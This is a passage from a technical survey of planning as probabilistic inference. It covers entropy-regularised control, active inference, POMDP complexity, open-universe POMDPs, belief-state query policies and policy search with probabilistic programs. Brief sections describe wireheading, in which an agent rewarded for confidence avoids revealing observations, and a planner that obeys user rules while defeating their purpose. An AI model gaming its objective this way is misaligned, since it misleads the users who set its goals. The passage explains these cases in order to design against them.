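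Levine's remedy is to hold the dynamics fixed. The engine may adjust the probabilities of actions in the light of success, but it has to leave the world's probabilities as the model gives them. In the calculation this changes one line. Let V(s') be the value of the next state s' and Q(s,a) the value of taking action a in state s. Plain conditioning computes

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log of the average of exp(V(s'))

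and the repaired version computes

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + the average of V(s')

A very good but improbable next state dominates the upper formula but counts only in proportion to its probability in the lower one. The repaired agent takes the gamble with probability 0.007, the same as the program that averages first.

The repair doesn't change how the agent treats its later choices. In both versions the value of a state is V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)), which is higher when many actions are acceptable. The left branch has value 1.02 and the right branch 2.80, because the right offers ten good actions and the left only one. The agent therefore still goes right with probability 0.86. It maximises expected reward plus the entropy of its policy, where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. Engineers sometimes want this, since a varied policy explores more. If the agent should only maximise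 reward, the rewards need to be larger relative to the entropy. Multiplying every reward by ten makes the agent go left with probability 0.94, and with the dynamics fixed, the larger rewards don't lead it to gamble.

The repair makes assurance harder. An engine proven to condition correctly is no longer the right tool, because the repaired agent does not use the conditioned distribution. Levine calls this departure from ordinary inference "a bit unsatisfying" and then shows that the repair is a form of variational inference, which turns inference into optimisation.

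### An entropy term for planning

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues use that family to work out exactly how planning differs from the other questions an engine can answer. They start from a standard identity. If f(run) is the weight of a run, then

log Σ f(run) = the maximum over q of [ average of log f(run) under q + H(q) ]

where q can be any distribution over runs and H(q) is its entropy. The weight f contains the dynamics and the exponentiated rewards, and nothing about the policy. The authors show that each common type of inference maximises an expression like the one in brackets, with the same first term and a different entropy term. In the table, x is the current state, x' the next state, a the action and N the number of actions. H(a|x) is the average spread of the action once the state is known.

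| Type of inference | What it computes | Entropy counted at each step | Tractable if the agent sees the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Total weight of all runs | H(x',a\|x) | Yes |
| Planning | Average weight under the best policy | H(x'\|x,a) | Yes |
| Marginal MAP | Average weight under the best fixed sequence of actions | H(x',a\|x) − H(a) | No |
| MAP | Weight of the single best run | None | Yes |
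| Marginal with random actions | Average weight when actions are picked uniformly | H(x',a\|x) − log N | Yes |

MAP stands for maximum a posteriori, the most probable explanation. Every row except MAP also counts the entropy of the first state.

The planning row is the paper's main theorem, and its proof is short. If we put an unknown policy into the weight of each run and apply the identity, the policy appears only as the average of log π(a|x), where π(a|x) is the probability that it takes action a in state x. For any given q, the best policy matches q's action probabilities, which makes that average equal to −H(a|x). This cancels the actions' contribution to the total entropy and leaves H(x'|x,a). The planning objective therefore includes a term for uncertainty about the world but no bonus for having many acceptable actions, so a planner values the left branch correctly.

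Inference is still optimistic about luck despite the theorem. At λ = 1, all five types of inference in the table rank the gamble first because they all exponentiate the reward. The planning row gives expected reward only as λ approaches zero. In that limit the problem becomes a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves reliably.

Of the rows, marginal inference gives the highest value estimate, followed by planning and then marginal MAP. MAP and the random-action version give lower estimates than these three. If the world is deterministic, planning, marginal MAP and MAP all agree, which explains why Attias's method and others like it can work well on nearly deterministic problems.

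Marginal MAP does poorly when events are unpredictable because it commits to its actions in advance. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues tested this on a problem with six locations and a knob. With the knob at its highest setting, the agent can jump to the goal from anywhere else, but the right action depends on where it is. Turning the knob down makes the choice of action matter less and cuts the final reward from 1 to 0.33. Their planner left the knob alone, waited until the last step, checked its location and jumped, for a reward of 1. The method based on marginal MAP used its first five moves to turn the knob all the way down and collected 0.33. Replanning after every move didn't prevent this, because it made each new plan as if the agent would never react to anything. A perfect MAP agent would average about 0.13.

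If the agent can see the state and there aren't too many states, the planning row reproduces value iteration, another textbook algorithm. The new theory is meant for states made up of many variables, like the room with thirty toys, where nobody can list all the states. For these, the paper introduces value belief propagation, in which small groups of variables exchange messages until their estimates agree. The method is approximate and may never converge. The paper also derives a linear program that gives an upper limit on the expected reward of any policy. This limit is useful for assurance because a policy that comes close to it must be nearly optimal in the model, however the planner found it.

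On 5,000 small random problems, value belief propagation beat even exact versions of every other type of inference when the dynamics were very noisy. When the dynamics were close to deterministic, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better because they had no approximation error. A second test used 60 problems from a 2011 planning competition, in six groups. Value belief propagation clearly beat SOGBOFA-LC, a marginal MAP method that had come second in the 2018 competition, in the two groups with appreciable randomness, and was competitive in the other four. None of the competition problems was as noisy as the random ones where planning inference had its largest advantage, so the practical gain is so far moderate.

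### Adding a reward for information

Active inference is a theory of behaviour with roots in neuroscience. Its agents minimise expected free energy, which means both seeking preferred outcomes and reducing uncertainty. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) shows that minimising expected free energy also amounts to a choice of entropy terms. The paper starts from marginal inference, adds the planning correction of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, and then adds three more kinds of term. The first concerns the spread of the next state. The second penalises ambiguity, which is how noisy the observations in a state are. The third rewards novelty, which is how much an observation is expected to reveal about unknown features of the world, such as the layout of a map.

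The paper describes the planning part on its own as maximising expected reward, which is true only under certain conditions. When all actions are equally likely in advance and the terms for information have not yet been added, the objective is the one in the 2024 paper with λ set to 1. This is expected reward minus the penalty for imagined luck. It gives the gamble a value of 2.70, so the agent takes it. The objective equals expected reward if the world is deterministic or if the solver holds the dynamics to the model, as Levine does. The 2024 objective also approaches expected reward as λ goes to zero. A developer who relied on the paper's description alone could accidentally build a risk-seeking agent, and an exact solver would not reveal the mistake.

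Nuijten and colleagues tested the corrections in three small grid worlds, with 1,000 episodes for each method:

| Method | Frozen Lake: success | RockSample: average reward | Wumpus World: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal inference | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| With planning correction | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| With planning and next-state corrections | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Full active inference | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

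In Frozen Lake, the agent has to avoid holes that it can sense only poorly from a distance, but it can use a step to switch to a much more accurate scan. In RockSample, each of three rocks may be good or bad. The agent can check a rock from afar, sample it for a reward or a penalty, or leave for a fixed reward of 1. Only the agent using the full method checked any rocks, and it collected 98.7% of the good ones. Agents using the other methods went straight to the exit. In Wumpus World, where the agent looks for gold among pits and a monster, even the full method failed more often than it succeeded.

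These results don't show that an agent needs a separate preference for information. The tiger agent has no such term in its utility, but it still listens because it foresees that a roar will change which door it opens. The planners in the grid worlds can't predict such changes. Their policies depend on the agent's position, and they keep beliefs about the layout fixed during planning, so a check can't lead to a better decision later in the plan. The novelty term compensates for this limitation. The paper compares its method only with related ones, not with a planner that works on belief states, so it's unclear how much of the gain such a planner would get from the reward alone.

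A bonus for information also changes what the agent is trying to do. The tiger agent gives up reward to listen only while the answer might affect its choice, but an agent with a novelty term may give up reward for facts it will never use. The exact formula matters, too. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (Nuijten and Lukashchuk, 2025) derived an earlier correction that penalises ambiguity but does not reward novelty. In RockSample, where a check has no other value to these planners, the agent checks the rocks only if the formula rewards novelty.

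The full method also loses the convergence guarantees of ordinary message passing. Its entropy terms have opposite signs, so the solver minimises over some quantities while maximising over others. A damping setting had to be tuned by hand for each environment.

### How hard each question is

Computer scientists compare problems by how the time or memory needed grows with the size of the input in the worst case. The questions in this section differ greatly by that standard:

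- Marginal inference takes polynomial time when the variables form a chain or a tree, as they do in a simple decision problem over time. In networks with many loops it is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every case.
- Marginal MAP is NP-hard even on trees.
- Finding the best policy for a POMDP with a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, as Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 for horizons no longer than the list of states. It is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.
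- For a POMDP with an infinite horizon, the question whether some policy achieves more than a given value is undecidable. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case.

The best policy for an agent that sees the state is not on the list because it is easy to find. A planner can start at the last step and work backwards, solving each state separately. The best fixed sequence of actions is harder to find, even though there are far fewer sequences than policies, because each action has to suit every state the agent might be in at that step. Partial observation causes similar trouble, since the agent must act the same way in all the states it can't tell apart.

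These results apply to whole families of problems. If PSPACE-complete problems have no fast algorithm, as nearly everyone believes, then no planner is fast on every POMDP. Individual POMDPs can still be easy. The tiger problem, for example, is trivial because only the lead matters. But a planner's good record on one set of problems is weak evidence of how it will do on the next. In the competition problems, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues ran every method with look-aheads of four and nine steps and kept the better result, because looking further ahead made the estimates worse on some problems.

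Undecidability is a less serious obstacle for an agent that discounts the future. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and each step counts for 95% of the one before, everything after step 180 can change the total by less than 0.002. A planner can ignore those later steps and still get within 0.004 of the best value. The remaining problem is a POMDP with a horizon of 180, which is decidable but may be too slow to solve in practice.

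The hardness comes from the search for the best policy. Computing the expected reward of a given policy with a small memory takes polynomial time in a model with a manageable number of states. It can therefore be feasible to prove that a policy is good enough even when proving it optimal is not.

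## A robot that does not know which objects exist: open-universe POMDPs

A POMDP needs a list of states, which is hard to write for a robot that doesn't know how many toys are in the room. An open-universe model can express this uncertainty. In *First-Order Open-Universe POMDPs*, Srivastava, Russell and colleagues (2014) set out to extend BLOG, the language of the radar example, from inference to decisions. They found it hard to describe what the agent can observe and do.

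### Objects without names

BLOG itself has no actions. *The BLOG Language Reference* (Li and Russell, 2014) lists eight kinds of statement, which declare objects, define distributions, record evidence and specify queries. None of them expresses a choice or a reward.

The manual's first example is an urn of balls, each equally likely to be blue or green. Someone draws a ball, notes its colour with 80% accuracy and puts it back, eight times in all. The program names the draws, `Draw[0]` to `Draw[7]`, but not the balls. One line makes the number of balls equally likely to be one, two, three or four. If the noted colours alternate between blue and green, the probabilities of one, two, three and four balls become about 8%, 27%, 31% and 34%.

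The program can still refer to a ball indirectly. The expression `ballDrawn(Draw[0])` means whichever ball was drawn first, which is one definite ball in each possible world. So a user can ask, for example, how likely it is that the first two draws produced the same ball. The manual gives a probability of 29%.

The same expression causes trouble once the agent can act. Suppose there are two balls, and an agent with perfect eyesight draws a blue one and puts it back. It earns a reward if the next ball it draws is also blue. If it reaches into the urn, it succeeds with probability 75%, because half the time it finds the same ball, and otherwise the other ball is blue half the time. But if the modeller has included the action "take out `ballDrawn(Draw[0])`", a planner will compute a probability of 100%, because the model lets the agent pick out the first ball again, even though it can't tell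 the two balls apart by touch.

Observations have the same problem. BLOG users enter evidence by stating the value of an expression, such as "the first two draws produced the same ball". A modeller could list this expression as an observation for the agent, even though no camera could detect it if the balls look alike.

Such a mistake does little harm in ordinary inference, because whoever enters the evidence will notice that they don't have it. It is more serious in planning, because a planner searches for the most valuable action, and an impossible action can easily have a higher value than any possible one.

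### Seeing a cup and picking it up

Srivastava and colleagues responded with semantic definitions for decision problems. A POMDP that follows them is provably consistent with the agent's sensors and actuators. The definitions cover cases such as seeing a new object and picking it up, which, according to the paper, nobody could previously represent or solve. Sanner and Kersting's *Symbolic Dynamic Programming for First-Order POMDPs* had already used logical statements about "all" or "some" objects to plan for many states at once.

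For example, a robot may have to pick up a cup from a shelf that has a 30% chance of holding one. Its camera reports an object 90% of the time if a cup is there and 10% of the time if not. The robot's reward is −1 for looking, 10 for grasping a cup and −5 for grasping at nothing.

Before it looks, the robot has no name for the cup, so its plan can't start with "pick up cup 1". It has to plan to look first and, if the camera reports an object, call that object X and reach for X. The sighting supplies both the name and a position to reach towards. The camera reports a real cup with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and a phantom with probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so the plan's expected value is −1 + 0.27 × 10 − 0.07 × 5 = 1.35. Reaching for the shelf without looking has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5.

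Now suppose the modeller adds the action "pick up the nearest cup", which does nothing if there is no cup. Its expected value is 0.3 × 10 = 3, and it doesn't require looking first, so a planner will choose it. An exact inference engine computes all three values correctly, but the robot can't carry out the chosen plan. A specification consistent with the robot's sensors and actuators has to leave that action out.

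Such a proof relies on a description of the sensors. If the camera actually reports phantoms half the time, looking and then grasping is worth −0.05, and the robot would do better to stay put. The specification is still consistent with what the robot can sense, but its rate of phantom reports is wrong.

### Planning from a sample of beliefs

To solve these problems, Srivastava and colleagues use a variant of point-based value iteration. The tiger problem shows how the standard method works. A plan in this sense includes what to do after each possible sound, and it has one expected total if the tiger is on the left and another if it is on the right. Here are two plans for an agent with two actions left:

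| Plan | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Open the right door now | 9 | −101 |
| Listen, then open the right door if the roar comes from the left, otherwise listen again | 6.5 | −17 |

A plan's value at any belief is the average of its two totals, weighted by the belief. The two plans are equally good when the agent is 97.1% sure that the tiger is on the left. After two roars from the left, the agent is 97.0% sure, just below that threshold, so it should listen, which has a value of 5.8 compared with 5.7 for the other plan.

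The agent has 11 possible plans for two actions and 229 million for five. Point-based value iteration avoids comparing them all by considering only a sample of beliefs, such as those the agent is likely to reach. It works backwards from the last step and keeps only the best plan for each sampled belief. The agent could follow any plan the method keeps, so the computed value is never higher than what the agent can achieve in the model. But the method may miss better plans for beliefs outside the sample.

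The standard version stores one number per state for every plan it keeps. That is impossible if the number of cups has no limit, because there are then infinitely many states, so an open-universe planner needs a different version.

*Tru-POMDP* (2025) uses a language model to suggest which objects might be present and where. The planner treats the suggestions as a weighted set of hypotheses, discards those that the observations contradict and adds new ones when needed. The weights come from the language model's confidence scores, so a proof about the planner wouldn't establish that the weights are accurate.

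### Rules with open thresholds

A consistent specification stops the planner from relying on impossible actions, but the planner may still choose a possible action that the user would object to. *Belief-State Query Policies for User-Aligned POMDPs* (Bramblett and Srivastava, 2024) addresses this by letting users constrain the planner with belief-state queries, which are questions about the probability that the agent assigns to something. An early technical report on open-universe POMDPs had already used such queries in policies, with thresholds picked at random.

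In their main example, a robot on a spaceship loses contact with the ship. The fault may be in the robot or in the ship, and the robot has to reach the right repair station. Every repair risks causing new faults, and the user would rather take that risk with the robot than with the ship. The user therefore writes:

```
if P(robot is broken) > t1:  go and repair the robot
else if P(ship is broken) > t2:  go and repair the ship
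else:  wait
```

The planner chooses the probability thresholds t1 and t2 to minimise the expected number of steps to the right station, so the user doesn't have to set them. Each step before the goal has a reward of −1, and there are no other rewards to design.

The rules refer to the robot's beliefs, but the goal refers to the true state of the robot and the ship. Bramblett and Srivastava make this distinction because rewarding an agent for its beliefs can lead to wireheading, in which the agent earns reward without achieving what the user wanted. If a robot were rewarded for being confident that the ship was sound, it could earn more by avoiding observations that might reveal damage.

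### Why finitely many evaluations are enough

The thresholds can be any numbers between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many pairs to choose from. Most of them lead to identical behaviour. The robot starts with a 50% belief in each fault, and at every step it gets one reading about itself, which is right 60% of the time, and one about the ship, which is right 75% of the time. An earlier version of the paper, *Belief-State Query Policies for Planning With Preferences Under Partial Observability*, shows that, as in the tiger problem, each belief depends only on a lead d, here the number of "broken" readings minus the number of "working" ones. If a sensor is right with probability p, the belief in a fault is

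pᵈ / (pᵈ + (1 − p)ᵈ)

| Lead | Belief that the robot is broken | Belief that the ship is broken |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 75% |
| 2 | 69% | 90% |
| 3 | 77% | 96% |

The robot's belief about itself is never between 60% and 69%, so it behaves the same way whether t1 is 62% or 68%. With a horizon of 12 steps, it makes its last decision after 11 readings. The lead then has 23 possible values, from −11 to 11. Each threshold therefore has at most 24 settings that lead to different behavior, so there are at most 24 × 24 = 576 policies to compare. To plot the cost, Bramblett and Srivastava sampled 251,001 pairs of thresholds.

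The general proof uses a strategy tree. The tree starts at the robot's initial belief and has one branch for each rule that might apply. Each of these branches splits again for every possible observation, which leads to a new belief, and the pattern repeats up to the horizon. The spaceship problem has three rules and four possible pairs of readings, which makes 12 branches per step and 144 complete paths after two steps.

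The beliefs along a path depend on the actions and observations but not on the thresholds. If the second rule applied when the robot's belief was 60% for itself and 75% for the ship, then t1 must be at least 60% and t2 must be below 75%. Each path therefore gives a list of inequalities that the thresholds have to satisfy. Some lists are contradictory. If the robot heads for its own station at 50%, it can't choose another rule at 60%, because t1 would have to be both below 50% and at least 60%. Such contradictions eliminate a third of the 144 paths.

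Bramblett and Srivastava call the set of paths that remain possible under given thresholds a braid. Two pairs of thresholds with the same braid give the same policy up to the horizon, so they have the same expected cost. With finitely many rules, observations and steps, there are finitely many paths and therefore finitely many braids. The expected cost is therefore piecewise constant, meaning that the space of thresholds divides into finitely many regions with the same cost throughout each. A planner that can compute costs exactly needs to evaluate only one point per region.

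The number of regions is finite but can still be far too large, because it can grow exponentially with the horizon. Bramblett and Srivastava's algorithm, Partition Refinement Search, finds the regions as it goes. It starts with one region that contains all the thresholds, draws a point from it and simulates one run. It then works out which thresholds would allow that run, splits the region accordingly and records the cost. After many repetitions, it returns the region with the lowest estimated cost.

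The probability of returning the best region provably approaches 1 as the number of simulations grows without limit. Like the convergence theorem for the Gibbs sampler, this result gives no error bound for a run that stops after an hour.

The weakness matters less here because every policy the algorithm considers follows the user's rules. If the search stops too early or gets its cost estimates wrong, the robot may take longer than necessary, but it won't break a rule. In the 2014 work, the consistency proof covers the problem given to the planner, but the agent's behaviour still depends on which policy the search finds. With belief-state queries, whether the agent follows the rules depends on the belief update and a few lines of code that check the rules, not on the search. A correctness proof for the inference engine is therefore more useful for this kind of agent, because it covers the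 belief update.

### The price of obedience

Bramblett and Srivastava tested their algorithm on four problems. One was a harder version of the spaceship problem, with a horizon of 12. The other three had a horizon of 100:

- A car has to change lanes before its own lane ends, without knowing the position or speed of a car in the other lane.
- A rover has to collect one rock of each type, if a safe one exists, and breaks down for good if it samples a bad rock.
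- A robot that is unsure of its location has to visit a bank and then a store while avoiding dangerous parts of a city.

Compared with random thresholds, optimised thresholds cut the expected cost by 16% on the spaceship problem and by more than two thirds on the other three problems. They also doubled the success rate on the rock and store problems.

The comparison with planners that were not given the rules is more informative. DESPOT, a general POMDP planner that looks ahead from the current belief, had a 20% lower expected cost on the spaceship problem and a 13% lower one on the store problem. Bramblett and Srivastava counted one of its runs as compliant if any thresholds at all could have produced it. Even so, DESPOT followed the rules in only 7.3% of spaceship runs and in none of the store runs. The rules therefore excluded behaviour that an ordinary planner would choose, and the comparison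 gives a rough idea of how much they raised the expected cost.

The rules helped on the harder problems. DESPOT reached the goal in only 0.5% of runs on the rock problem and couldn't run on the lane problem. SARSOP, a point-based planner, failed to converge to a policy, which Bramblett and Srivastava attribute to the long horizon. The user's rules contain knowledge about how to do the task and leave far fewer policies to search.

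Even a simple objective can miss what the user wants. In the spaceship problem, the objective was to minimise the average time, with a failed run counted as 12 steps. Two standard optimisation methods found thresholds whose policies averaged 8% more time than the new algorithm's but reached the goal 18% more often. This can happen because a policy that succeeds in half of its runs after 5 steps averages 8.5 steps, while one that succeeds in 60% of runs after 10 steps averages 10.8. A user who mainly wanted the radio fixed might prefer the standard methods' policies.

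### Obeying the rules and still going wrong

The planner can satisfy the user's rules in ways that defeat their purpose. In a version of the spaceship problem with both stations five steps away, one of the two low points of the cost has t1 at about 16% or less. Even four "working" readings in a row leave the robot's belief in its own fault at 16.5%, so it walks to its own repair station whatever the sensors report. This satisfies the rule "repair the robot if it is probably broken" only because the planner set the threshold for "probably" so low. The user could prevent this by limiting the thresholds, for example by requiring t1 to be at least 70%, but the policy would then be slower.

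Badly chosen rules can also exclude useful actions. In the lane problem the car has four actions: speed up, slow down, keep its speed or change lanes. The user's rules mention only the last three, so a car that has slowed down can never speed up again, even if that would be safest.

The rules also apply to the robot's beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose t2 is 85% and the ship's sensor is 75% accurate in the model. After two "broken" readings the robot's belief is 90%, so it goes to repair the ship. If the sensor is actually only 55% accurate, the correct belief is 60%, and the robot should have waited, even though it followed the rule as defined in the model. In larger problems the beliefs would also have to be approximate, as Bramblett and Srivastava acknowledge, which adds another source of error.

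The 2024 framework also assumes a finite set of named objects instead of an open universe, so its theorem does not cover a robot that finds an unexpected toy. The proof needs only finitely many rules, observations and steps, so it could probably be extended to unknown objects, although computing the beliefs would be harder.

A planner that is unsure of its model can plan for several at once. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2025) studies problems in which the true model is one of a finite set of POMDPs. For the spaceship, one model could assume that the ship's sensor is right 75% of the time and another 55%. But all the models must have the same states, actions and observations, so this approach can't help if they all leave out the same object.

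## Searching for policies with an inference engine: three test problems

The user of the spaceship robot wrote a policy with two unknown thresholds, and a special-purpose algorithm found values for them. A general inference engine can also find these values if the policy is part of a probabilistic program. The program draws the unknown parameters at random, simulates an agent that uses them, and weights the run by the reward the agent earned. The engine then returns a distribution over policies in which better parameters are more probable.

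### Random changes to a policy

In 2011 Wingate, Goodman and colleagues, in *Bayesian Policy Search with Policy Priors*, gave each policy π the probability

P(π) ∝ prior(π) × exp(V(π))

where V(π) is its expected total reward. Their engine uses the Metropolis–Hastings rule. It starts from one policy, proposes a random change, always accepts a change that raises the weight and sometimes accepts one that lowers it. If the prior is uniform, a change that lowers V by 1 goes through 37% of the time. After many proposals, the programmer keeps the policy with the highest value.

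The prior guides the search. In a simple maze, a prior that favoured steps to the north found good policies faster than one with no preference, and one that favoured the south did very badly. Another prior left the favoured direction open and let the engine learn it during the search. This prior soon did almost as well as the northern one.

Another maze had its start at the lower right and its goal at the upper left. The agent earned extra reward for progress only in the first half of the maze. Policies made of single steps stopped where the extra reward ended. Policies that could reuse sequences of moves, such as four steps north and two west, learned useful sequences in the first half and used them to reach the goal.

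The prior also affects the answer. A policy that is three times as probable under the prior ends up more probable than one whose expected reward is higher by 1, because that extra reward multiplies a policy's probability by only e¹, or about 2.7. An exact engine would therefore sometimes rank the worse policy higher, as Wingate and colleagues acknowledge.

### Following the gradient

Van de Meent, Paige and colleagues (2016), in *Black-Box Policy Search with Probabilistic Programs*, replaced the random changes with steps in a calculated direction. Their program draws the policy's parameters θ from a distribution with adjustable settings λ. The algorithm repeats four steps:

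1. Run the program 1,000 times, each time with a new θ, and record the total reward R.
2. For each run, compute ∇ log p(θ), which shows how a change in λ would affect the probability of drawing that θ.
3. Multiply this by R and average over the runs.
4. Move λ a small distance in the resulting direction.

The average in the third step estimates the gradient of the expected reward J:

∇J(λ) = average of [ R × ∇ log p(θ) ]

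In the earlier choice between a certain payoff of 1 and a gamble worth −4 on average, λ is the log-odds of gambling and starts at 0, which means even odds. ∇ log p is 0.5 for a run that gambles and −0.5 for a run that plays safe. The average of R ∇ log p is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × (−0.5) × 1 = −1.25. A step of 0.1 times this amount lowers the probability of gambling from 50% to 47%, and further steps bring it close to zero. In practice the algorithm also subtracts a baseline from R to reduce noise in the estimate.

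The method is a small modification of variational inference, which looks for the distribution q that maximises

average under q of [ βR + log p(θ) − log q(θ) ]

Here p is the prior over policy parameters and β is the inverse temperature. Inference does not change the simulated world's probabilities. The last two terms penalise q for moving away from the prior. Van de Meent and colleagues reset the prior to the current q after every step, so the penalty and its gradient are zero at the start of the next step, which leaves only the gradient of expected reward. An engine that already performs this kind of inference needs little extra code to search for policies. The resulting method is a version of REINFORCE, a standard learning algorithm from 1992.

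The paper also states that maximising expected reward is equivalent to maximising the average of exp(βR). This is wrong in general. With β = 1, the gamble has the higher average of exp(R), yet the algorithm correctly moves away from it.

Even with a correct gradient, the search can stop at a policy that no small change improves, although a much better one exists. The search is also limited to policies the program can express.

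### The Canadian traveller

The first test problem is a journey through a road network in bad weather. The traveller knows the length of every road and the probability that it is open, but learns whether a road is blocked only on reaching one end of it. *Path Finding under Uncertainty through Probabilistic Inference* (Tolpin, Paige and colleagues, 2018) describes the problem as PSPACE-hard, so it is at least as hard as finite-horizon POMDP planning.

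Van de Meent and colleagues wrote an agent that follows open roads it has not tried yet and turns back at dead ends. Its policy gives each road a number, and at a junction the agent takes the open road with the highest number. They tested it on five networks with 20 junctions and five with 50, with 60% to 100% of the roads open. Learning converged in every run of more than 100 steps, or about 100,000 simulated journeys.

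The learned policies did about as well as the "optimistic" policy, which always takes the shortest route, assuming that every unseen road is open. The paper describes their performance as close to optimal, but the optimistic policy requires no learning and can do badly on other maps. Suppose a town is 6 km away over a bridge or 10 km away by a road that is always open. The bridge is 5 km from the start and closed half the time. The optimistic traveller drives 6 km if the bridge is open and 20 km if they have to turn back and take the other road. That averages 13 km, compared with 10 km for taking the other road from the start.

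Tolpin, Paige and colleagues applied ordinary Metropolis–Hastings to similar networks. After about 1,000 iterations, their policies gave average distances 50–80% shorter than random choices at junctions did. Learning and testing took around 80 seconds per network. But their program multiplies each journey's weight by exp(−distance) before averaging over the weather. Like the program that chose the gamble, it can therefore favour a policy with a chance of a very short journey over one with a shorter average distance. On the map with the bridge, it would choose the bridge with probability 96%.

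### The rover and the guessing game

RockSample, the second problem, appeared earlier as a test of active inference. A rover starts at the left edge of a square field, and its sensor gets less accurate with distance. In the 2016 version, the rover gains 10 for each good rock and 10 for reaching the right edge, and loses 1 for each move.

Van de Meent and colleagues simplified the decisions considerably. The rover can use its sensor without penalty, works through the rocks from left to right, and never samples a bad one. The engine only has to learn how likely the rover should be to visit a rock, given its location and the sensor reading. The learned routes look sensible. On a 5 × 5 field, for example, the rover always stops at a rock that lies on its way to another. However, the paper doesn't compare these routes with those of any other planner, and removing the penalty for sensing removes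 the interesting part of RockSample, deciding when a reading is worth taking.

The third problem is based on the children's game Guess Who. One of 24 people is the target, and the agent can ask 19 yes-or-no questions about things like hair colour and glasses. Each answer is correct 90% of the time. After a fixed number of questions, the agent names its best guess. If it first asks whether the target is a woman and the answer is yes, its belief that the target is one of the five women rises from 21% to 70%.

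The learned policy scores each question with a weighted sum of the agent's beliefs about the 24 people, lowers the score of questions it has already asked, and picks a question with probability proportional to its score. It has 456 weights to learn. The policy clearly beat both asking random questions and a rule that picks whichever question would be best if it were the last. Van de Meent and colleagues found this surprising for such a simple policy.

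The second baseline's first move makes this less surprising. If only one question remains, every question is equally good at the start, because each raises the chance of a correct guess from 4.2% to 7.5%. The rule therefore scores a question that splits the group 9 to 15 the same as one that splits it 5 to 19, although the more even split usually helps more later.

### What solves these problems now

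The three tests showed that a short program and a general engine could find reasonable policies. According to *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2025), the best current POMDP planners mostly work differently, planning while they act by simulating possible futures from the current belief. POMCP, a widely used example from 2010, repeatedly draws a possible state, simulates a sequence of actions and observations, and records the total reward in a tree of histories. It tries promising actions more often but keeps testing the others. It then takes the best-looking action, updates its belief and starts again. The paper also discusses methods that turn a POMDP into an inference problem, and notes that one well-known family of them finds only local optima.

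RockSample is still in use. *POMDPPlanners* (2026), a software package, has it among its nine benchmarks and includes POMCP and several of its successors as planners. *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (2025) uses a version with two rovers, a 20 × 20 map and 20 rocks. Each rover has 25 possible actions, so there are 625 joint actions, and there are about 168 billion combinations of rover positions and rock qualities. The paper's planner earned clearly more reward than POMCP and another leading planner at every time limit from 0.01 to 1 second per step.

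*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) provides further evidence on whether an agent needs a separate reward for information. It uses tree search over beliefs, which, unlike the active-inference planners described earlier, can account for how a check would change later decisions. On an 11 × 11 field with 11 rocks, agents with and without the information reward both earned 13.64. On a 7 × 7 field with eight rocks, the information reward raised the total by 7.82. Good look-ahead can therefore make this reward unnecessary, but a search of limited depth may still benefit from it.

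### Moving the averaging into the program

Tolpin, Zhou and Yang (2020), in *Bayesian Policy Search for Stochastic Domains*, object that the 2016 method handles chance in its algorithm instead of in the program. Each run gets a weight of exp(reward), and the method maximises expected reward only because of how its algorithm uses these weights. An exact inference engine running the same program could return a risk-seeking policy. They also object that the method overwrites its prior at every step, so the prior is only a starting point and expresses no knowledge about good policies.

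Their alternative is nested conditioning, which Tom's restaurant program already used. An inner query averages the reward before the outer program weights the policy. To make sampling easier, they replaced the exponential with the older rule that the probability of success rises linearly with reward, here from 0 at the lowest possible reward. A single simulated run then gives an unbiased estimate of that probability.

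They also adapted Metropolis–Hastings to this model. Their sampler redraws all the chance events, proposes a new policy and runs the old and new policies on the same events. If the new policy earns more, the sampler switches to it. Otherwise it switches with probability equal to the new reward divided by the old one, both measured from the lowest possible reward.

The paper's correctness proof contains a mistake. The sampler accepts every redraw of the chance events, but the distribution it is supposed to sample from gives more weight to events in which the current policy does well. Suppose one policy always earns 2, and another earns 10 with probability 0.3 and 1 otherwise. Their average rewards are 2 and 3.7, so if the lowest possible reward is 0, the second policy should have a probability of 65%, but the sampler gives it 46%. At the very low temperatures meant to isolate the best policy,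 this falls to 30%, because the sampler then gives more weight to whichever policy wins more often. On the traveller and RockSample problems, the sampler's results were similar to the 2016 results, so the experiments did not expose the error.

A sounder version followed in Tolpin, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Conditioning*. Ordinary conditioning uses one observed value y. Stochastic conditioning uses a whole distribution D of values and gives x, the unknown quantity, the weight

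exp( average over D of log p(y|x) )

In planning, x is the policy, D describes the weather or other chance events, and log p(y|x) is the reward. The weight is then the exponential of the average reward, which the restaurant program computes. If D contains only one value, the formula reduces to ordinary conditioning. Once the programmer states in the program that chance events need averaging, several algorithms can do the inference.

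In one test, a boat had to cross a square lake in shifting wind. The policy had one unknown parameter, the estimated cost of each remaining unit of distance. The engine's estimate of the best value was between about 3.5 and 3.9 for all three lake sizes. The resulting policies had lower costs than always heading straight for the goal, and they came closer to the optimum as the temperature fell.

### Preferences as probabilities

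None of this explains why the reward should be exponentiated. A common answer is that softmax choice describes people who make mistakes. Tolpin and Dobkin (2021) reply in *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar* that varied behaviour need not be mistaken. In their example, Bob eats scrambled eggs on 60% of mornings and porridge on the rest. A reward-maximising model would have him eat eggs every day, which would probably make him less happy.

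They propose to specify preferences directly as probabilities. The difference in reward between eggs and porridge is then the log-odds, log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, and the exponential turns it back into 60%. The conditioned distribution is the behaviour the agent should have, so no separate search for a best policy remains. A correctness proof for the engine would therefore cover more of such an agent.

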